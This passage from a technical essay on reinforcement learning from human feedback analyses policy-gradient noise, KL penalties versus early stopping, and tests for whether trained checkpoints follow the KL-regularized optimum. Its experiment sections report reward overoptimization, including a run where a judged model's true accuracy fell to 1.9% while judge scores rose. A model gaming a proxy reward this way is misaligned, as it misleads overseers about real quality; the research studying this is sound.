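if the probabilities do not change much. For C at the start of training, with $\eta=0.1$ and $T=1$, one response per step gives a standard deviation of about 1.4, nearly as large as the intended change of 1.5. With 64 responses per step it is about 0.18. Batches must therefore be large compared with $\eta T/\pi$ to keep the rare responses near the path, which is impossible for most of the texts that a language model could write.

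### How noisy natural steps commit to a poor response

The noise can also become permanent. If all rewards are positive, every sampled response gains probability, so a poor response that appears a few times in a row becomes more likely to appear again.

Sampled natural policy gradient can settle on the worse response even when exact natural gradient would always favour the better one. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Beyond variance reduction*, using a bandit with two responses whose rewards were 1 and 0. They subtracted a baseline of −1, which in effect added 1 to both rewards, and did 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The policy settled on the worse response in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

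Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) prove in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that, when natural policy gradient uses sampled gradients without a baseline, every response in a bandit with positive rewards has a positive chance of taking all the probability in the long run. This holds even when the rewards contain no noise, and a larger fixed batch size does not remove the problem.

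The reason is how quickly the policy commits. Suppose that each draw of a poor response halves the chance of drawing anything else, starting from ½. The chance of never drawing anything else is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac78\cdots\approx0.29.$$

If the chance of drawing a different response instead falls as ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the chance of never drawing one is ½ · ⅔ · ¾ ⋯, which shrinks to zero, so another response eventually appears. Under sampled natural policy gradient, repeatedly drawing one response makes the chance of drawing any other fall exponentially, as in the halving example. Under ordinary policy gradient on softmax logits, that chance falls in proportion to one over the number of draws, and with sampled gradients the policy converges in probability to the best response.

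Mei and colleagues generalize this into a tradeoff. Roughly, an algorithm that responds the same way to repeated draws of good and bad responses cannot both be certain to reach the best response and have a chance of converging faster than $1/t$. They suggest doing several independent runs as a remedy. If each run fails 22% of the time, three runs would all fail about 1% of the time.

Another remedy is a better baseline. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), a follow-up to both papers, proves that subtracting the current expected reward, with suitable step sizes, makes sampled natural policy gradient converge to the best response with probability 1, at a rate of $1/t$. The baseline helps because a response with below-average reward now loses probability when training draws it. The paper also shows that the variance of the updates stays unbounded, so the baseline does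 not help by making the variance finite. Chung and colleagues construct a bandit where the lowest-variance baseline can lead to a poor response, while another with higher variance always leads to the best one.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which estimates this baseline. But the convergence theorem concerns reaching the best response, and does not guarantee that the odds among equally good responses stay the same. In the bandit of Lochab and colleagues, sampling alone changed those odds.

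Whether a KL penalty prevents commitment depends on how training estimates it. Suppose a sampled run with no baseline keeps drawing B, with a reward of 1 and $\beta=0.5$. If training computes the penalty exactly for all three responses, it limits B's probability to about 0.83, so A and C keep appearing. If training subtracts the penalty only from the reward of the sampled response, B can take over because its net reward stays positive, never falling below $1-0.5\log(1/0.3)\approx0.40$.

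### How many samples natural policy gradient needs

Barua and Khodadadian (2026), in *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient*, prove that sampling need not make natural policy gradient inefficient. They consider problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, where the rewards are known but the transitions between states are not. Their version of the algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected reward after about

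$$\frac{SAH^4}{\varepsilon^2}$$

sampled transitions, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case by more than such factors. Halving the allowed error requires four times as many samples, and doubling the number of steps requires sixteen times as many.

The algorithm avoids the commitment problem because it can query every action in every state, even actions the current policy is unlikely to choose. The difficulty in language-model training is different because the next prefix is known once the model chooses a token, but the reward is unknown until the complete response is scored. A developer could start generation from any prefix and force any next token, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{15}$ possible prefixes of just three tokens, so training has to rely mostly on responses the model is likely to write.

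## What language-model experiments show, and how to test a checkpoint

In the best-known experiment comparing early stopping with a KL penalty, the two methods gave the same gold reward at the same KL divergence, although the unpenalized checkpoints were not on the tilting path. Later experiments also found differences in gold reward. The log-probabilities and rewards of sampled responses provide a direct test of whether a particular checkpoint is on the path.

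### The same gold reward at the same KL divergence

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, because human comparisons are expensive to collect. Its scores were the gold reward. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 comparisons, always labeling the response with the higher gold score as the better one. For the policies, they took GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations and used PPO to train them against a proxy.

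Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, varied the KL penalty coefficient with the policy and the proxy reward model fixed at 1.2 billion parameters each. A larger coefficient made gold reward level off sooner but did not change the curve of gold reward against KL divergence from the initial policy, so they called the penalty's effect "akin to early stopping". Penalized runs earned more proxy reward at the same KL divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, so the paper's other experiments use no penalty. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, followed them in omitting the penalty from PPO runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

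As explained earlier, the lower proxy reward of the unpenalized runs means that they had left the tilting path. A comparison with best-of-n sampling suggests that they were a long way from it. Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. If no two responses tie, its KL divergence from the reference policy is

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

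and ties can only make it smaller. For $n=1{,}000$ this is 5.9. If proxy rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of 1,000 responses is on average $3.24\sigma$ above the mean, and the frontier at the same KL divergence is $3.44\sigma$ above it. Best-of-n sampling therefore comes within about 6% of the frontier in this case. Gao and colleagues found that PPO without a penalty used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same amount of optimization. They point out that some changes to a policy increase its KL divergence without increasing either reward.

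Whether KL divergence or proxy reward better predicted gold reward depended on which policies were compared. Gold reward followed KL divergence and not proxy reward among PPO runs with different penalties, but it followed proxy reward more closely than KL divergence when PPO was compared with best-of-n sampling. If all these policies had been on the tilting path, either number would have identified the policy, so both would have predicted gold reward equally well.

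### How KL divergence grew during training

Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of PPO steps. With the larger penalties, it levelled off. Following the tilting path would produce both patterns, but so would following many other paths. Moving the parameters steadily in any fixed direction also makes KL divergence grow quadratically at first, whether or not that direction increases the reward. Purely random steps would make it grow in proportion to the number of steps. So quadratic growth is evidence against a run dominated by random noise, but it does not show that the run followed the tilting path.

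The final reward gain and KL divergence of penalized runs give a sharper check. If the reward variance $V$ stays roughly constant, a converged run on the path has a reward gain of $V/\beta$ and a KL divergence of $V/(2\beta^2)$. Doubling the coefficient $\beta$ should then halve the gain and reduce the KL divergence to a quarter. A developer who has already trained models with several coefficients can check this without new runs.

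After the same number of steps, a policy with 6 billion parameters had a lower KL divergence than one with 1.2 billion, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. A KL budget chosen on the smaller model would therefore have transferred to the larger one better than a step count. This evidence comes from only two policy sizes.

### Equal optima but different models

Ackermann and colleagues compared reference resets with a fixed KL penalty on a task of summarizing Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward and labelled 278,496 pairs of summaries for training the proxy. They trained the policies with GRPO without its normalization terms and with one update per batch, which amounts to ordinary policy gradient with the group's average reward as a baseline. In most runs they reset the reference every 200 steps. The table gives the share of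 posts for which the gold reward model scored the policy's summary above a reference summary.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed penalty | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In the exact bandit, resets only weaken the penalty, so a smaller fixed coefficient should do equally well. But on Pythia 1B, none of the fixed coefficients matched the resets. One comparison was between a fixed coefficient of 0.06 and a coefficient of 0.3 with resets. These have the same theoretical optimum after five rounds, though six were complete by step 1,200, when the exact match would have been 0.05. At that step, the two runs had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a significantly higher gold reward. Proxy reward rises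 all along the tilting path, so two checkpoints on the path with the same proxy reward would be the same policy. At least one of these runs must therefore have left the path.

Ackermann and colleagues also tried a schedule that keeps the original reference and lowers the coefficient to $\beta/i$ in round $i$. If every round converges, this schedule has the same optimum in each round as resetting the reference. On Pythia 1B, the schedule did better than a constant coefficient but worse than resets.

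This comparison is less conclusive, because short rounds put the schedule at a disadvantage even in the bandit. The tilt strength approaches each round's target at rate $\beta$ with resets, but at rate $\beta/i$ with the schedule. If each round is long enough for the run with resets to cover 86% of the distance to its target, the tilt strength after five rounds is $4.32/\beta$ with resets and $3.63/\beta$ with the schedule. Both would be $5/\beta$ if the rounds converged. Some of the difference in gold reward at a given step could therefore come from how far each run has moved along the same path, a problem that the comparison at similar proxy rewards avoids.

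In runs of 1,500 total steps, longer rounds gave a better tradeoff between gold reward and KL divergence, which the bandit cannot explain. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the improvement to flatter optima.

### Stopped runs with and without a penalty

In another experiment, they stopped runs early both with and without a penalty. The task was to follow instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, and GPT-4.1 Nano both provided the preferences for training the proxy and judged the final responses. They used each run's win rate during training to decide when to stop it.

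| Qwen 2.5 model | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% |

If these runs had followed the tilting path in small steps, the unpenalized run would have passed through every policy available to the penalized one, and its best checkpoint would have been at least as good. The penalty's advantage of 4 to 9 percentage points is therefore evidence against early stopping being equivalent to a KL penalty. Resets did not clearly improve on a fixed penalty in these runs.

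The advantage may have other explanations. Ackermann and colleagues tried several penalty coefficients and reported the best, which favours the penalty. An unpenalized run also changes faster, so its best policy is easier to miss between evaluations. The results were noisy. When they repeated the whole 1.5B pipeline, including the reward model, the penalized runs scored 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%. The runs in the table are also not matched by KL divergence, so the table cannot show how different the policies were.

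The same paper's results on school mathematics depend on how reliable the reward is. When a program checked the answers, the 0.5B model reached 52.1% accuracy without a penalty and 44.2% with $\beta=0.05$. A correct answer earned up to 2 points, so the penalized optimum would multiply the original model's odds of giving a correct answer rather than an equally well-formatted wrong one by $e^{2/0.05}=e^{40}$. It would solve almost every training problem that the original model ever solves. The penalty therefore probably lowered accuracy by slowing or redirecting training, and the run ended well before reaching that optimum.

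When a language model judged the answers instead, by the end of training the 1.5B model's true accuracy had fallen from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty but risen to 55.5% with one. In a similar run on the 0.5B model, true accuracy peaked early while the judge's scores kept rising, so stopping at the peak would have avoided much of the damage.

### What the theory of coverage collapse proves

Huang and colleagues offer another reason for resetting the reference, based on how often a policy produces its best responses. They measure this by response coverage,

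$$\mathcal C_\pi=\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\text{best responses}\mid x)}\right],$$

the average number of samples needed to see a best response, so a smaller number is better. Best-of-n sampling needs roughly $\mathcal C/\varepsilon$ samples per prompt to return a best response with probability $1-\varepsilon$, where $\mathcal C$ is the coverage of the reference policy. Huang and colleagues look for training algorithms whose costs are also polynomial in $\mathcal C$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

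Ordinary policy gradient does not have this property. In the bandit described earlier, it needs exponentially many steps with or without a KL penalty, and $\mathcal C_\pi$ grows from at most 6 to the exponential of a multiple of $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$. Huang and colleagues call this growth coverage collapse.

Their theorem on reference resets specifies how accurate each round must be. In each of $T$ rounds, the target is the current policy multiplied by $e^{\eta r}$ and normalized. Suppose the KL divergence from each new policy to its target is at most

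$$\frac{1}{64\,\mathcal C\,T^2\log(eT)}.$$

Then the final expected reward is within $\log(2\mathcal C)/(\eta T)$ of the maximum. With $\mathcal C=6$ and $\eta=1$, getting within 0.1 of the maximum takes 25 rounds, and the KL divergence between each round's final policy and its target must be at most about $10^{-6}$. In this example, the best responses keep at least half their original probability for at least 76% of prompts.

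Those conditions are stricter than common practice. Huang and colleagues note that many recipes take only one to four gradient steps per round, and recommend solving each round more accurately. Their analysis also treats each response as a single unit.

Coverage collapse does not explain the summarization result by itself. It slows the growth of the proxy reward, which training maximizes, but at step 1,200 the runs with and without resets had similar proxy rewards. They differed in gold reward, which the theory does not include. The advantage of resets in that comparison must therefore come at least partly from which of the responses with high proxy reward the policy favoured.

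### Two optimizers with the same penalty

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, compared PPO with a method that builds the form of the penalized optimum into training. Their method, KLQ, represents the value of choosing token $a$ after prefix $s$ as

$$Q(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)}+V(s),$$

and fits it to estimates of the penalized return. Changing the estimated values automatically changes the policy.

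They trained models with 1 billion parameters on summarization and dialogue, using a range of KL coefficients. At the end of training, the two methods had very similar combinations of reward and KL divergence, and most of the differences looked like noise. We would expect this if both methods approach an optimum that does not depend on the optimizer, but it does not show that they produced the same policies. GPT-4o mini, acting as a judge, preferred KLQ's responses at every coefficient on both datasets. With only 32 prompts per dataset, a win rate of 60% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

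These runs all lasted 75,000 episodes. Runs with a small KL coefficient may have ended before reaching their optimum. If so, their effective coefficient was larger than the one Brown and colleagues set. The study also has no checkpoints from unpenalized runs stopped early, so it tests whether the penalty's result depends on the optimizer, not whether early stopping can replace the penalty.

### The log-ratio test

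A more direct test uses the formula for the tilting path. For a policy on the path,

$$\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}=\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x).$$

If we plot log-ratio against reward for several responses to one prompt, the points should lie on a straight line with slope $1/\beta$. The intercept can differ between prompts, but the slope must be the same. Its reciprocal, $\beta$, is the checkpoint's effective KL coefficient, even if training used no KL penalty.

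To run the test, a developer samples responses to training prompts from both the reference policy and the checkpoint, scores them with the reward used in training, and adds up each response's token log-probabilities under each model. Sampling from both helps cover responses that the checkpoint has stopped producing, as well as those that were rare under the reference policy but became common during training.

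Here are three policies for the example with rewards 0, 1 and 2.

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Log-ratios | Slope from A to B | Slope from B to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.279, 0.379, 0.343 | −0.768, 0.232, 1.232 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.300, 0.450, 0.250 | −0.693, 0.405, 0.916 | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| 0.272, 0.248, 0.480 | −0.792, −0.189, 1.569 | 0.60 | 1.76 |

The policy in the first row is on the path, with $\beta=1$. The other two are not on the path for any coefficient.

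A policy can fail the test despite a high correlation. For the policy in the second row, a regression on samples from the reference policy has an $R^2$ of 0.96, although one slope is more than twice the other. The fitted slope is 0.90 with samples from the reference policy and 0.82 with samples from the policy itself, whereas a policy on the path would have the same fitted slope for both.

The third row shows that even a converged run with a KL penalty can fail. GRPO implementations often estimate the penalty by averaging $w-1-\log w$ over sampled responses, where $w$ is a response's reference probability divided by its current probability. The average is the correct KL divergence, but differentiating it with the samples held fixed gives the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, with the two policies in the opposite order. In the bandit, training then settles at

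$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\beta+J(\pi)-r(y)},$$

which gives the third row when $\beta=1$. Ackermann and colleagues included their penalty in the loss and used their software's standard estimate. If it was this one, a coefficient of 0.3 with five resets and a fixed coefficient of 0.06 did not have exactly the same optimum, which might account for part of the difference between those runs.

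Right-or-wrong rewards take only two values, and a straight line fits any two points, so the test is whether the log-ratio is the same for all correct responses to a prompt, and likewise for all incorrect ones. In the earlier example with two correct responses, ordinary policy gradient gives them log-ratios that differ by 0.43 at a 70% success rate and by 2.1 at 99%.

The way a checkpoint fails can point to the cause.

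| Pattern | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| Straight lines with different slopes for different prompts | Scaling of advantages, uneven sampling of prompts |
| A curve instead of a line | Ordinary gradients, Adam, clipping, the way training estimates the penalty |
| Different log-ratios for equal rewards | Collapse onto common responses, sampling noise, shared parameters |

For instance, natural steps with GRPO's scaled advantages would produce the first pattern, so each prompt would pass the test alone.

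If a checkpoint is on the path, the formula holds exactly for every response, so any deviation not caused by numerical error or randomness in the reward means the checkpoint is off the path. A trained language model will almost certainly deviate somewhat, and the deviation is more noticeable in long responses. Suppose each token's log-ratio has an independent random part with a standard deviation of 0.02. Over 1,000 tokens, the sum of these parts has a standard deviation of 0.63. If the true slope and the standard deviation of the reward are both 1, this noise accounts for 29% of the variance in log-ratios.

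Huang and colleagues use the average squared deviation from this line, with the current policy as the reference, to analyse algorithms such as the one used to train the Kimi models. They prove convergence when this average is small enough in every round. The required accuracy becomes exponentially stricter as the largest deviation grows, because the average can be small even when errors on rare responses are large. A developer should therefore check both the average and the largest deviations.

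A stopped run may fail the test without differing from a penalized one, because a model with limited flexibility may be unable to reach the path at all. In the example where a response must be polite and cite a source, polite and impolite responses without a source both have a reward of zero, but their log-ratios differ by 1.75 even at the penalized optimum.

### Predicting the frontier from reference samples

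Reweighting reference samples, which can predict gold reward before training, can also predict the frontier itself. For each prompt, draw $N$ responses from the reference policy, score them, and give response $i$ the weight $w_i=e^{\lambda r_i}$. The path policy at tilt strength $\lambda$ then has an estimated expected reward and KL divergence of

$$\hat\mu=\frac{\sum_i w_ir_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{KL}}=\lambda\hat\mu-\log\Bigl(\frac1N\sum_i w_i\Bigr).$$

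Averaging both over prompts, using the same $\lambda$ for every prompt, gives one point on the frontier. Repeating this for other values of $\lambda$ traces the frontier. A checkpoint clearly below the frontier is off the path.

The distance from the path has a simple form. Let $\pi_\lambda$ be the path policy with the same expected reward as the checkpoint $\pi$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\lambda\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

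So the extra KL divergence that a checkpoint has used to reach its reward equals its KL divergence from the path. The policy $(0.30, 0.45, 0.25)$ has an expected reward of 0.95 and a KL divergence of 0.204, whereas the path reaches that reward at 0.193. The difference is only 0.011, and at equal KL divergence the policy's reward is 0.013 below the frontier. A noisy evaluation could easily miss differences this small, but the two slopes in the log-ratio test make it obvious that the policy is off the path.

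We can use the same weights to predict any other measurable property of a response, such as its length. If a checkpoint matches the predicted reward and KL divergence but produces much longer responses than predicted, it is not on the path. If we compute the weights from gold scores instead of proxy scores, the method estimates the highest gold reward possible at each KL divergence. Wen and colleagues wanted to compare policies with this maximum but considered it hard to compute. They instead compared policies trained on the proxy and gold rewards with the same settings, but those policies may have different KL divergences.

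### When there are too few samples

To judge how far to trust the estimate at a given tilt strength, we can calculate the effective sample size,

$$\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which estimates how many equally weighted responses would be about as informative. For normally distributed rewards it is roughly $N e^{-2K}$ at a KL divergence of $K$, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially.

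| KL divergence | Samples per prompt for an effective size of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 740 |
| 2 | 5,500 |
| 3 | 40,000 |
| 5 | 2.2 million |

The estimated KL divergence cannot exceed $\log N$, the value it reaches when a single response has all the weight. The estimated frontier is too low well before this limit. With 1,000 samples and normally distributed rewards, the estimated curve ends at a KL divergence of 6.9 and an average reward gain of $3.24\sigma$, while the true frontier there is $3.72\sigma$. A checkpoint there with a gain of $3.4\sigma$ would appear to beat the frontier despite being well below it. Averaging over more prompts does not remove this bias, since it affects every prompt in the same direction. Huang and colleagues note the same problem when training algorithms estimate $\log Z$ from a batch, and they also remove it by sampling more responses per prompt.

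Hard prompts with right-or-wrong rewards show the same problem in a simple form. If the reference policy succeeds 1% of the time, 64 samples have a 53% chance of including no correct response. When none is correct, the method predicts a success rate of zero at every tilt strength, although the path policy would succeed half the time at tilt 4.6.

Samples from the checkpoint can extend the range. Weighting each response by $e^{\lambda r-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its log-ratio, makes the samples represent the path policy at tilt $\lambda$. If the checkpoint is the path policy for that $\lambda$, all responses to a prompt get the same weight, so no samples are wasted. But if the checkpoint has almost stopped producing some good responses, its samples will probably miss them, and equal weights can then be misleading. Reference samples can reveal the missing responses if the reference policy produces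 them reasonably often.

### Comparing a stopped run with a penalized run

To find out whether stopping early could have replaced a particular penalty, a developer can train with and without the penalty and choose a checkpoint from each run at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. The KL divergence between the two checkpoints, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, is the average of $\log\pi_1(y|x)-\log\pi_2(y|x)$ over responses from $\pi_1$. This divergence would be zero if both runs had followed the tilting path.

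This comparison can reveal differences that don't appear on a plot of gold reward against KL divergence. In the earlier example, two trained policies shared a point on such a plot, but the KL divergence from the first to the second is 0.018, about two thirds of their divergence from the reference policy. The comparison also works when the model is too limited to reach the path, because it measures the difference between the runs directly. The result should be compared with the divergence between two penalized runs that differ only in random seed, since those runs will not produce identical models either.
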